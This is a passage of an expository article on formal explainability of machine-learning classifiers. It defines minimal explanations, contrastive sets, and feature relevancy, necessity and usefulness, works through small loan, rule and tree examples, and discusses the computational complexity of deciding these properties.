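# Feature relevancy and feature necessity: deciding whether an input occurs in some or in every minimal explanation of a decision

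## Minimal explanations and the two questions asked about a feature

A classifier is a program that reads the values of a list of features, such as an applicant's income and repayment record, and returns a class, such as "approve" or "refuse". Formal explainability is a branch of computer science that explains individual classifier decisions with logical guarantees. Its basic explanation is a minimal set of features whose values determine the decision, whatever values the other features take. One decision may have many such sets. Researchers therefore ask whether a given feature is relevant, meaning that it occurs in at least one of these sets, and whether it is necessary, meaning that it occurs in every one.

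The two questions come from logic-based abduction, the study of which hypotheses would account for an observation. Eiter and Gottlob analysed both in 1995, according to *Abductive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Framework* (2024). Audemard, Bellart and colleagues applied them to classifiers in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021). Huang, Cooper and colleagues give a practical motive for asking them in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022). They want to know whether a sensitive feature occurs in at least one explanation of a decision, and whether a feature of no interest must occur in all of them.

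### Sufficient sets and minimal explanations

A classifier takes m features, numbered 1 to m, and F denotes the whole set. Each feature has a domain of possible values, which may be 0 and 1, a list of categories or a range of numbers. An input is a list of values x = (x₁, …, xₘ), and κ(x) is the class that the classifier gives it. κ must produce at least two classes, since otherwise there is nothing to explain. An instance is a particular input v together with its class κ(v).

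A set S of features is a sufficient set for the instance if holding those features at their values in v guarantees the class:

for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

"For all x" means every combination of values that the domains allow. The full set F is always sufficient, because only v agrees with v on every feature. The empty set is never sufficient, because κ is not constant. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because any input that agrees with v on the larger set also agrees with v on the smaller one, and so has the same class as v.

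A minimal explanation is a sufficient set that has no sufficient proper subset. Checking whether a sufficient set of 20 features is minimal takes only 20 sufficiency checks, even though the set has 1,048,575 proper subsets. Each check leaves out one feature and tests whether the other 19 are still sufficient. These checks are enough because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, a 19-feature subset containing it would be too.

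The same fact lets us find a minimal explanation by starting with F, going through the features in any order, and discarding each one whose removal leaves the set sufficient. After m checks, the remaining set is a minimal explanation, and which one it is depends on the order.

Minimal explanations of the same decision can differ in size, so a minimal explanation is not always the smallest. Audemard and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four yes-or-no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and a sympodial growth habit. For a plant with all four, one minimal explanation consists of fragrant flowers and sympodial growth. Another consists of one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. This larger explanation is also minimal because none of its three features is redundant.

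A minimal explanation is also called an abductive explanation (AXp), a sufficient reason or a prime implicant explanation, and a sufficient set is also called a weak abductive explanation.

### A loan decided by majority

The majority classifier, one of two small examples from Huang and colleagues, has four features, each with value 0 or 1. It accepts an input when at least two of features 1, 2 and 3 equal 1, regardless of the value of feature 4.

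Suppose the classifier decides whether to grant a loan. Feature 1 is a steady income, feature 2 is a clean repayment record, and feature 3 is a protected attribute such as sex, coded so that the value 1 counts in the applicant's favour. Feature 4 is whether the applicant applied online. An applicant with the values (1,1,1,1) gets the loan.

Four features have 16 subsets, and the 8 that contain at least two of features 1, 2 and 3 are sufficient. If features 1 and 2 are held at 1, the count is at least two whatever values the other features take. If only feature 1 is held, features 2 and 3 could both be 0, and the bank would refuse. The sets {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} are sufficient but not minimal, because both contain the smaller sufficient set {1,2}. The minimal explanations are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}.

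Let A be the collection of all minimal explanations of an instance. A feature is relevant if it lies in the union of the sets in A, and irrelevant otherwise. It is necessary if it lies in the intersection of those sets. Since F is sufficient, it contains at least one minimal explanation, so A is never empty and every necessary feature is also relevant. For the successful applicant, the union is {1,2,3} and the intersection is empty, so features 1, 2 and 3 are relevant, feature 4 is irrelevant, and no feature is necessary.

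The protected attribute is thus relevant without being necessary. Income and repayment record are enough to guarantee the loan, so a bank that gave {1,2} as its explanation would be giving a correct one, but it would leave out {1,3} and {2,3}, which both contain the protected attribute. A single explanation therefore may not show whether a feature is relevant. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (2022) tests for bias by checking whether any minimal explanation contains the feature Male.

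One can list three explanations, but realistic models often produce too many to list. Audemard and colleagues trained decision trees on images of handwritten digits and found one image whose classification had 482,185,073,664 minimal explanations, some of which differed in many pixels. Another image had 19,115,685, but answering the two questions gave a summary short enough for a person to inspect, with 6 necessary pixel values and 94 relevant ones.

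### A rejection with a necessary feature

The three-rule classifier also has four features with values 0 and 1. It accepts an input if x₁ = x₂ = 1, x₁ = x₄ = 1, or x₃ = x₄ = 1, and rejects it otherwise. The instance is (0,1,0,0), which satisfies none of the rules.

To guarantee the rejection, a set has to block every rule. Holding feature 1 at 0 blocks two of them. The remaining rule needs both x₃ and x₄, so holding either one at 0 blocks it. The minimal explanations are therefore {1,3} and {1,4}. Every sufficient set includes feature 1, because with features 2, 3 and 4 held, x₂ is 1 and switching x₁ to 1 makes the rule on x₁ and x₂ fire. So feature 1 is necessary, and features 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary. Feature 2 is irrelevant because its value, 1, can only help an input to be accepted.

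Whether a feature is relevant or necessary can change from one instance to another. The same classifier accepts (1,1,0,0) only because of the rule on x₁ and x₂. The only minimal explanation of that decision is {1,2}, so feature 2, which was irrelevant for the previous instance, is necessary for this one.

The definitions also apply to features with more than two values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, describe a decision tree that recommends films by length, rating, year and whether the film is historical. It recommends a 90-minute, non-historical film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85. This decision has two minimal explanations, length with rating and length with year. As in the three-rule classifier, one feature is necessary (length), two are relevant but not necessary (rating and year), and one is irrelevant (whether the film is historical).

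### Contrastive sets

A person who wants to know why a decision came out as it did may also want to know why it did not come out otherwise. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use the example of a loan: "Why did I get the loan?" and "Why didn't I get the loan?" call for different kinds of answer. For the second kind, look for a set Y of features whose values one can change, leaving all the others alone, so that the class changes:

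there is an x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A minimal contrastive set is a set Y that meets this condition and has no proper subset that meets it. Y meets the condition exactly when the features outside Y do not form a sufficient set.

In the loan example, the applicant keeps the loan if only one of features 1, 2 and 3 changes, because the other two are still at 1, but loses it if any two change. In the three-rule example, changing feature 1 alone is enough for acceptance. If feature 1 stays at 0, only the rule on x₃ and x₄ can fire, and both values must change for it to do so. The table also includes the orchid tree.

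| Classifier and input | Minimal explanations | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, (1,1,1,1) | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
| Three rules, (0,1,0,0) | {1,3}, {1,4} | {1}, {3,4} |
| Orchid tree, (1,1,1,1) | {1,4}, {2,3,4} | {4}, {1,2}, {1,3} |

In each row, every minimal explanation hits every minimal contrastive set, meaning that the two share at least one feature. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that this always holds. They also proved that the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal contrastive set, and that the same holds with the two swapped. They derived the theorem from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

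The half needed here has a short proof. If a set S misses some minimal contrastive set Y, then one can change the class by changing features in Y while keeping all of S fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, then some change outside S alters the class, so the features outside S include a minimal contrastive set, which S misses. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every minimal contrastive set, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

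Both questions about a target feature t now have a second form.

- The feature t is relevant if and only if it lies in some minimal contrastive set.
- The feature t is necessary if and only if {t} is a minimal contrastive set by itself.

The statement about necessity is easier to verify. If {t} is contrastive, every hitting set must contain t. If it is not, every minimal contrastive set contains a feature other than t, so the set of all features except t hits them all. That set is therefore sufficient and contains a minimal explanation without t.

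A feature t is relevant, meaning that it occurs in some minimal explanation, exactly when it occurs in some minimal contrastive set. If a minimal explanation S contains t, removing t from S must leave some minimal contrastive set unhit, and that set must contain t. Conversely, if t lies in a minimal contrastive set Y, consider the set made up of t and every feature outside Y. This set hits Y at t, and it hits every other minimal contrastive set because none of them fits inside Y. It is therefore sufficient, and any minimal explanation within it must contain t, the only one of its features that belongs to Y. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, drew this consequence from the theorem, and later work routinely relies on it, including *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026).

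The table confirms this. Feature 2 of the three-rule classifier appears in neither column, and feature 1 is the only feature in the right-hand column. In the orchid tree, growth habit (feature 4) appears alone and is necessary.

Deciding relevancy is also called the feature membership problem or the explanation membership problem. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that contrastive sets are also called "necessary reasons". These have little to do with necessary features. The loan decision, for example, has three necessary reasons but no necessary feature.

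*ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for querying classifiers, defines a necessary feature as one that lies in every sufficient set, minimal or not. This is equivalent to requiring the feature to lie in every minimal sufficient set, because every sufficient set contains a minimal one. Dropping minimality from the definition of relevancy would make every feature relevant, because every feature lies in the full set F, which is sufficient. Much of the difference in difficulty between the two questions comes from relevancy's dependence on minimality.

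### How computer scientists grade difficulty

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input, here the description of the classifier and the instance. P is the class of questions that some program answers in polynomial time, meaning its running time stays below a fixed power of the input size. One example is whether a given decision tree can ever output a given class. Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that checking the leaves answers this question, provided that no path through the tree contains contradictory conditions.

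NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether a random forest, a collection of decision trees that decide by majority vote, can output a given class. Inspecting the leaves of a single tree isn't enough to answer this, but if the forest can output the class, one suitable input proves it, and running the forest on that input checks the proof. The standard NP question, satisfiability (SAT), is whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, setting b to true proves that "(a or b) and (not a or b)" is satisfiable.

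A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is in coNP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. For example, the input (1,0,0,1) proves that {1} is not sufficient for the loan, because it agrees with the applicant on feature 1 but gets a refusal.

A question is hard for a class if every question in the class translates into it in polynomial time. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. SAT is NP-complete, and so is the question about forests. Marques-Silva's proof translates SAT into the forest question. It starts with a formula of n clauses, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. For each clause, it builds a tree that votes 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails, then adds n − 1 trees that always vote 0. Class 1 wins only if all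 n clause trees vote for it, which requires the whole formula to be true. A fast method for the forest question would therefore give a fast method for SAT, and so for every question in NP.

An NP oracle is a hypothetical subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. With such an oracle, finding one minimal explanation of a forest's decision takes at most one call per feature, since each sufficiency check amounts to determining whether a counterexample exists. In practice, a SAT solver replaces the oracle. Marques-Silva reports that SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables, although they are not guaranteed to be quick on a particular formula.

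Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") lies above NP and coNP. It is the class of questions of the form "is there a choice such that every reply satisfies a condition?", where a program can check the condition in polynomial time. For example, we can ask whether some value of a makes "a or b" true for every value of b. Setting a to true does, but no value of a works for "a equals b". Deciding such questions for formulas in general is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An oracle can test any single choice by looking for a reply that violates the condition, but the number of choices may be exponential.

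Relevancy fits this form. The choice is a set S that contains the target feature and is no longer sufficient when that feature is removed. The replies are all the inputs that agree with v on S, and each must get the class κ(v). With 30 features, 536,870,912 sets contain the target feature.

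## Necessity and use anywhere in the model: tests that change one feature

To decide whether a feature is necessary, it is enough to change that feature alone and see whether the decision changes. This takes no search through sets of features, even though necessity is defined in terms of every minimal explanation.

Let v[t=b] be the input that has value b for feature t and agrees with v on every other feature. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that t is necessary for the decision on v if and only if

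κ(v[t=b]) ≠ κ(v) for some value b.

The proof uses the set F∖{t}, which contains every feature except the target.

1. Suppose F∖{t} is sufficient. It then contains a minimal explanation. That explanation lacks t, so t is not necessary.
2. Suppose F∖{t} is not sufficient. Then none of its subsets is sufficient either, so every minimal explanation contains t, and t is necessary.
3. F∖{t} is sufficient exactly when every input that agrees with v outside t has the class κ(v). These inputs are the v[t=b], one for each value b that t can take.

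So t is necessary exactly when at least one v[t=b] has a different class.

The three-rule classifier rejects the input (0,1,0,0). Changing feature 1 gives (1,1,0,0), which the classifier accepts. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 gives (0,0,0,0), (0,1,1,0) or (0,1,0,1), all of which it rejects. Feature 1 is therefore the only necessary feature, and we learned this without finding any minimal explanations.

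The theorem restates that t is necessary when {t} is a contrastive set. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) had already proved it in that form, in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, for features with values 0 and 1. Capdevielle and Cifuentes allow features with any domain and any number of classes.

### What the test costs

The test needs one model evaluation for each value of the target feature. Suppose a neural network classifies images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey. Each of the 784 pixels has 255 other shades, so finding every necessary pixel takes 199,920 evaluations, plus one for the original image. The test takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, provided that the feature has few values.

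Huang and colleagues had given a weaker bound. Their proof contains steps 1 and 2, and they concluded that necessity is in P whenever the sufficiency check is. This result covers decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers (in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class). For neural networks, the sufficiency check is coNP-complete, so their result places necessity only in NP.

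Step 3 closes this gap. A sufficiency check is hard in general because many features may vary together. For example, 30 free features with two values each have 1,073,741,824 combinations. A necessity check frees only one feature, so it avoids this growth. This is also true for DNF classifiers, for which necessity is in P although relevancy is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

The test is easy only because necessity is such a strong condition, which is why Capdevielle and Cifuentes call their theorem "bittersweet". A feature is not necessary if the other features alone guarantee the decision. In the loan example, this is true of every feature.

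### Features with many values

A feature such as income may have infinitely many values, but a decision tree only compares it with fixed thresholds. Thresholds of 20,000, 35,000 and 50,000 divide incomes into four intervals. Two incomes in the same interval give the same result in every comparison, so we need to test only one income from each interval. With k thresholds there are at most k + 1 intervals, and k cannot exceed the number of nodes in the tree. The method works for any model that uses numerical features only in such comparisons, including random forests.

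Neural networks do arithmetic on their inputs, so they have no such list of thresholds. A ReLU network consists of units that output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. If only one feature varies, the graph of the network's final score against that feature consists of straight pieces, and checking the ends of the pieces would be enough to decide whether the feature is necessary. A network with one hidden layer of h units has at most h + 1 pieces, because each unit adds at most one bend.

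Deeper networks can have exponentially many. Two ReLU units can compute

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying f to its own output makes the graph rise and fall twice, and every further application doubles the number of pieces. Twenty applications need 40 units and produce 1,048,576 pieces.

Neither paper's theorem settles this case. Bassan and colleagues prove that necessity is in P for ReLU networks whose inputs are 0 or 1, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes use intervals only for models that compare values with thresholds. The problem isn't necessarily hard just because there are many pieces, since a method might skip most of them.

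Deciding necessity is NP-hard for real-valued features of deep ReLU networks, by a reduction from SAT. Each application of f gives one bit, which records whether the result lies in the lower or upper half of the range. After n applications these bits form a string, and each of the 2ⁿ possible strings comes from some starting value. Further layers can treat the string as a truth assignment to n variables and check a formula on it. ReLU units cannot separate the two halves sharply, so the network also subtracts a penalty from its score for values close to ½. The penalty keeps the starting value ½ in the original class, and some other starting value changes the class exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

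### One pass through a tree or a diagram

Testing a decision tree's features one by one repeats a lot of work. Capdevielle and Cifuentes find all the necessary features together, in time proportional to the number of features plus the number of nodes.

The method follows the instance's path from the root to a leaf. A feature that no node on this path tests cannot be necessary, because changing it does not change the path. At each node on the path, the method searches the branch that the instance did not take, looking for a leaf of another class while changing only the feature tested at that node. If the branch tests the same feature again, the search follows every outcome possible for the values that lead into the branch. The feature is necessary if the search finds such a leaf. The branches do not overlap, so the method visits each node at most once.

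The three-rule classifier can be written as a tree whose root tests x₁:

- If x₁ = 1, the tree tests x₂ and accepts if it is 1. Otherwise it tests x₄ and accepts only if that is 1.
- If x₁ = 0, the tree tests x₃ and rejects if it is 0. Otherwise it tests x₄ and accepts only if that is 1.

The tree tests x₁ and then x₃ on the input (0,1,0,0) and rejects it. Changing only x₁ sends the input down the other branch from the root, where x₂ = 1 leads to acceptance, so feature 1 is necessary. Changing only x₃ sends it down the other branch from that test, where x₄ = 0 still leads to rejection, so feature 3 is not necessary. Features 2 and 4 are not necessary either, because the input's path does not test them.

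Both halves of this tree end with the same test of x₄. A decision diagram can store that test once and let both branches lead to it. In a read-once diagram (also called a free binary decision diagram, or FBDD), no path tests the same feature twice. The method for these diagrams first works upwards from the leaves, computing the class that the instance would get from each node. It then follows the instance's path from the root. A feature is necessary if and only if some node on this path tests it and the node's two branches give the instance different classes.

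The criterion is correct because a read-once diagram never tests the feature again below that node, so the two branches give the classes for the feature's two values. In the example, the branches from the test of x₁ give acceptance and rejection, while both branches from the test of x₃ give rejection. The condition printed in Capdevielle and Cifuentes's paper mistakenly requires the two branches to agree, which would select the features on the path that are not necessary. Their method does not directly apply to diagrams that repeat a test, and they leave open whether such diagrams also have a linear-time method.

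### Features that matter for at least one input

Necessity and relevancy both concern a single decision. Capdevielle and Cifuentes add usefulness, a property of the whole model. A feature t is useful if changing it alone changes the class of at least one input. If t is not useful, removing it does not affect any decision.

They prove that three statements are equivalent:

- t is useful.
- t is necessary for the decision on at least one input.
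- t is relevant for the decision on at least one input.

The first two are equivalent by the one-feature test. The second implies the third because every necessary feature is relevant. It remains to show that a feature relevant somewhere is useful.

Let S be a minimal explanation of the decision on v that contains t. Since S is minimal, removing t leaves a set that is not sufficient, so some input w agrees with v on the rest of S but has a different class. Changing the value of t in w to its value in v gives an input that agrees with v on all of S and therefore has the class κ(v). This input and w differ only in t but have different classes, so t is useful.

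In the loan example, the protected attribute, feature 3, is relevant but not necessary for the applicant (1,1,1,1). Removing feature 3 from the minimal explanation {1,3} leaves only feature 1. The input (1,0,0,1) agrees with the applicant on feature 1, but the bank refuses it. Changing feature 3 back to 1 gives (1,0,1,1), which the bank approves. So the protected attribute alone decides the outcome for another applicant, one with a steady income and a poor repayment record.

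If a feature is relevant for one decision, the model thus depends on it, but the model can also depend on a feature that is irrelevant for a particular decision. For example, feature 2 of the three-rule classifier is irrelevant for (0,1,0,0) and necessary for (1,1,0,0).

### How hard it is to find out whether a feature is useful

Any method for testing whether two models are equivalent, meaning that they give every input the same class, can also decide whether a feature is useful. If the feature t takes the values 0 and 1, fixing it at 0 gives one model and fixing it at 1 gives another. The feature is useful exactly when these two models are not equivalent.

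Testing whether two models are equivalent also reduces to testing whether a feature is useful. Given two models M₁ and M₂ that accept or reject, we can add a new feature x and build a model that behaves like M₁ when x = 1 and like M₂ when x = 0. Then x is useful exactly when M₁ and M₂ are not equivalent. From these reductions, Capdevielle and Cifuentes conclude that usefulness is in P for decision trees and for ordered binary decision diagrams, in which all paths test the features in the same order.

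Bassan and colleagues state that deciding usefulness takes polynomial time for read-once diagrams, but a year later Capdevielle and Cifuentes list the problem as open, because nobody knows whether equivalence of read-once diagrams is in P. A polynomial method for usefulness would put equivalence in P, since the model built by combining two read-once diagrams is also read-once. The proof that Bassan and colleagues sketch goes through pairs of leaves. This works for trees, where only one path leads to each leaf, but exponentially many paths may lead to one leaf of a diagram. It is therefore safer to rely on their result only for trees.

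Capdevielle and Cifuentes make another slip when they write that usefulness is in coNP in general. It is in NP, because an input and a new value for t that changes the input's class are a short proof that t is useful, and running the model twice checks that proof. The opposite question, whether t is not useful, is in coNP.

For DNF classifiers usefulness is NP-complete. The hardness follows from a translation of SAT that Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, used for a closely related question. Start with a formula α made of clauses. For each clause, write a conjunction that holds when every alternative in the clause fails. Add one more rule, "x = 0", where x is a new feature. The resulting DNF classifier rejects an input only if α is true and x = 1. If some assignment makes α true, switching x from 0 to 1 on that assignment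 turns acceptance into rejection, so x is useful. If no assignment does, the classifier accepts everything and x is not useful. (To keep the classifier from being constant in that case, one can add another feature that every rule requires to equal 1.)

For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)", the rules are "a = 0 and b = 0", "a = 1 and b = 0" and "x = 0". When b = 1, the first two rules do not apply, so the outcome depends only on x.

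Deciding whether a feature is useful is hard even for a linear classifier, which accepts an input when a weighted sum of its features reaches a threshold τ. Let the features be 0 or 1, and let feature t have a positive weight w. Then t is useful exactly when some choice of the other features gives a total below τ but no lower than τ − w. If τ and all the weights are whole numbers and w = 1, that total must be exactly τ − 1. Deciding whether some of the other weights add up to this target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use this problem in their hardness proofs for linear models.

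### Counting the inputs that depend on a feature

A feature may be useful because it matters for one unusual input or for half of all inputs. Capdevielle and Cifuentes therefore score each feature by the number of inputs for which it is necessary. The score requires every feature to have finitely many values.

In the majority classifier, feature 3 is necessary when exactly one of features 1 and 2 equals 1, which is true of 8 of the 16 inputs. Features 1 and 2 are also necessary for 8 inputs each, and feature 4 is necessary for none. In the three-rule classifier, features 1 and 4 are each necessary for 8 inputs, and features 2 and 3 for 4 each.

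One can compute the score without going through the inputs one by one. Fixing t at each of its values gives one model per value. The score is the total number of inputs minus the number that all these models accept and the number that all of them reject. For decision trees with two-valued features, computing it takes time proportional to the square of the tree's size. Replacing each accepting leaf of one tree with a copy of the other gives a tree that accepts when both accept. This combined tree has at most about |T|² nodes, where |T| is the size of the original tree, and one pass through it is enough to count the inputs it accepts.

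Capdevielle and Cifuentes tested the score on three public datasets of house prices in California, demand for shared bicycles, and incomes of American adults. They grouped numerical values into 3, 4, 5 or 6 bins of equal width and trained 20 decision trees for each number of bins. Average accuracies ranged from 0.79 to 0.85. They compared the rankings with the features that earlier papers and users of Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, had reported as important.

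The expected feature usually scored highest, for example median income for house prices and the hour of the day for bicycles. Coarse bins led to some surprising rankings. With three bins, average household size came second for house prices, ahead of location. Capdevielle and Cifuentes suggest that three bins of longitude and latitude are too wide to pick out wealthy neighbourhoods. For incomes, the top three features with 5 and 6 bins were capital gains, years of education and family relationship, all of which they had expected to matter.

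This is modest evidence for the score. The reports describe which features help to predict the outcome in the data, but a particular tree may depend on different features. The score also gives equal weight to every combination of values, including those that no household or person has.

They also compared the score with SHAP, a widely used method for assigning importance to features, using the trees with 6 bins. The table gives the average number of features shared by the two rankings' top 1, 3, 5 and 7.

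| Dataset | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0 | 2.85 | 3.7 | 6.25 |
| Bicycle sharing | 1 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| California housing | 1 | 3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

The housing data have only eight features, so any two top-seven lists share at least six, and an overlap of 6.7 is weak evidence that the rankings agree. The perfect match in the top three is stronger evidence, since two random rankings would share about one feature there. On the income data, the rankings never agreed on the top feature, because SHAP always ranked relationship first and the usefulness score ranked capital gains first.

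### Questions about every input or a whole class

Bassan and colleagues also study features across all inputs. They call a feature globally redundant if it is irrelevant for every input, which is the same as not being useful. But they call a feature globally necessary only if it is necessary for every input, whereas a useful feature must be necessary for at least one.

Very few features are globally necessary. With two classes and features that are 0 or 1, a feature is globally necessary only if switching it changes the class of every input. This is true of every feature in a classifier that accepts an input when an odd number of its features equal 1. The majority classifier has three useful features, but none is globally necessary. If raising a feature's value can only help an applicant, that feature is globally necessary only when the classifier ignores all the others.

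They also define a global sufficient reason, a set of features whose values determine the class of every input. One decision may have exponentially many minimal explanations, but a classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of exactly the useful features. A set that omits a useful feature is not sufficient, because changing that feature alone changes the class of some input. The useful features are sufficient because changing the others one at a time never changes the class.

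For neural networks with binary features, necessity is harder to decide for all inputs than for one, while irrelevance is easier. Necessity goes from P to coNP-complete, because changing one feature of one input is no longer enough to decide it. Irrelevance is Π₂ᵖ-complete for one input, where Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems whose complements lie in Σ₂ᵖ. For all inputs it is coNP-complete, because a single input whose class changes with the feature is enough to refute it.

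Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) argue in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that these global conditions are too strict. A global sufficient reason must include every feature that ever matters, so it often contains nearly all the features. They replace the conditions with averages. For a single feature t, the average is the probability that the class changes when an input is drawn at random and t is given a new random value while the other features stay fixed. If all features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the new value differs from the old one half the time, so this probability is half the share of inputs for which t is necessary. For feature 3 of the majority classifier, it is 1/4. Under other distributions, common inputs count for more, which the usefulness score does not take into account.

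Audemard and colleagues call a feature irrelevant for a class if changing it never moves an input out of that class. With only two classes, the choice of class makes no difference, because if a change moves an input from "approve" to "refuse", reversing it moves the input back. A feature is then irrelevant for either class exactly when it is not useful. With three classes, the choice can matter, since a feature may separate the second class from the third without ever affecting whether an input is in the first.

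They also ask whether a value is mandatory for a class, meaning that every input in the class has it. Their example is a classifier that separates common hollyhocks from other plants by four features. It accepts five of the 16 possible inputs, and all five have deciduous foliage, so deciduous foliage is mandatory. A feature with a mandatory value is necessary for every input in the class, because changing the value always takes the input out of the class. The converse fails for the classifier that accepts inputs with an odd number of 1s. Each of its features is necessary for every accepted input, but no value is mandatory because accepted inputs can have either value of each feature.

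Both class-level questions are in P for decision trees. For example, one can decide whether a value is mandatory by checking whether any path to a leaf of the class allows a different value. Audemard and colleagues prove that both questions are NP-hard for DNF classifiers, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

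## Why relevancy can be harder than NP

To test whether a feature is necessary for a decision, it is enough to change that feature alone. No test this simple works for relevancy, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for many kinds of model. Computer scientists first encountered this difficulty in logic-based abduction, where they asked about hypotheses instead of features.

### Relevant and necessary hypotheses

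An abduction problem consists of a background theory, a list of hypotheses and an observation. An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observation. Suppose the theory says that a car does not start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. If the car does not start, "the battery is flat" is a minimal explanation, and so is "the tank is empty". Both hypotheses are relevant, but neither is necessary.

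Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*, trace feature relevancy back to three papers on this kind of reasoning. One of them, *Abductive and Default Reasoning* (Selman and Levesque, 1990), examines the ATMS, a popular procedure that lists all the explanations of an observation. The ATMS takes exponential time in the worst case, but the known proof relied on observations with exponentially many explanations, so the length of the list might have been the only reason it was slow. Selman and Levesque therefore studied tasks with short answers. They found that a program can generate some non-trivial explanations quickly, but that deciding whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis is NP-hard. They concluded that one probably cannot do better than listing all the explanations.

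Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl (1990), in *Hypothesis Classification, Abductive Diagnosis and Therapy*, studied how to classify hypotheses for diagnosis. Eiter and Gottlob (1995) then showed that for theories written as arbitrary propositional formulas, relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and necessity is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Necessity is therefore no easier than relevance in abduction.

For classifiers, necessity is much easier to decide because the hypotheses cannot contradict each other. In general, hypotheses can, as "the switch is on" and "the switch is off" do, so adding one to an explanation can ruin it. The hypotheses about a classifier's decision are the statements "feature i has the value vᵢ", which are all true of the input v, so adding one to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. The one-feature test for necessity relies on this property, which helps much less with relevancy because relevancy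 depends on sets being minimal.

### Guess a set, then check it

Relevancy is easier to place in Σ₂ᵖ with an equivalent definition of the class. A question is in Σ₂ᵖ if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time using an NP oracle.

For relevancy, the proof is a minimal explanation S that contains the target feature t. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva check it with one oracle call for sufficiency and one call per feature in S for minimality, so at most m + 1 calls for m features. The argument applies to any model whose sufficiency check can be done by an NP oracle. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang and colleagues list random forests, boosted trees, neural networks, decision lists (rules tried in order) and decision sets (rules without an order). Both papers describe the sufficiency check for such models as a problem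 in NP, although it is in coNP. This error doesn't affect the argument, because an NP oracle can also solve any coNP problem by reversing the answer to the corresponding NP problem.

### The two-check lemma

Most of those calls are superfluous. Both papers prove the following lemma:

If S is sufficient and S∖{t} is not, then every minimal explanation inside S contains t.

Every minimal explanation inside S contains t. Otherwise, one would lie inside S∖{t}, and since adding features keeps a set sufficient, S∖{t} would be sufficient, which contradicts the assumption that it is not.

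Because S is sufficient, it contains at least one minimal explanation, so if S passes both checks, t is relevant. Conversely, if t is relevant, any minimal explanation containing it passes both checks. Therefore t is relevant exactly when some set S passes both checks, and S does not have to be minimal. For a model with 100 features, checking a guess takes 2 calls instead of up to 101.

The three-rule classifier rejects the instance (0,1,0,0), and the target is feature 3. The set {1,2,3} is sufficient, but {1,2} is not, because the classifier accepts (0,1,1,1), which agrees with the instance on features 1 and 2. So feature 3 is relevant, even though {1,2,3} is not a minimal explanation. The minimal explanation inside it is {1,3}.

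The set {1,3,4} is also sufficient and contains feature 3, but it fails the second check because {1,4} is sufficient without feature 3. Adding features to S makes the first check easier to pass and the second harder. A search for S therefore cannot only add features or only remove them until it succeeds, as a search for one minimal explanation can. Practical algorithms for deciding relevancy are designed around these two checks.

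A single input can also take the place of S. Since S∖{t} is not sufficient, some input w agrees with v on S∖{t} but has a different class. The input w must differ from v on t, because otherwise it would agree with v on all of S. Now let S′ consist of t and every feature on which w and v agree. S′ includes S, so it is sufficient, and w still shows that S′∖{t} is not. This gives another form of the question:

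t is relevant if and only if there is an input w with κ(w) ≠ κ(v) such that every input that agrees with v on t, and on all the features where w agrees with v, has the class κ(v).

In the loan example, the bank refuses the applicant w = (1,0,0,1), who agrees with (1,1,1,1) on features 1 and 4. Holding those two features at 1 therefore does not guarantee the loan, but also holding the protected attribute at 1 does, so the protected attribute is relevant. The statement has the Σ₂ᵖ form, where the choice is the input w instead of the set S.

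### Clauses that contradict each other

Membership in Σ₂ᵖ only sets an upper bound on how hard relevancy can be. Showing that it can be as hard as any problem in the class requires reducing a known Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem to it. Huang and colleagues reduced from a problem about sets of clauses in their 2021 paper on graph-based classifiers.

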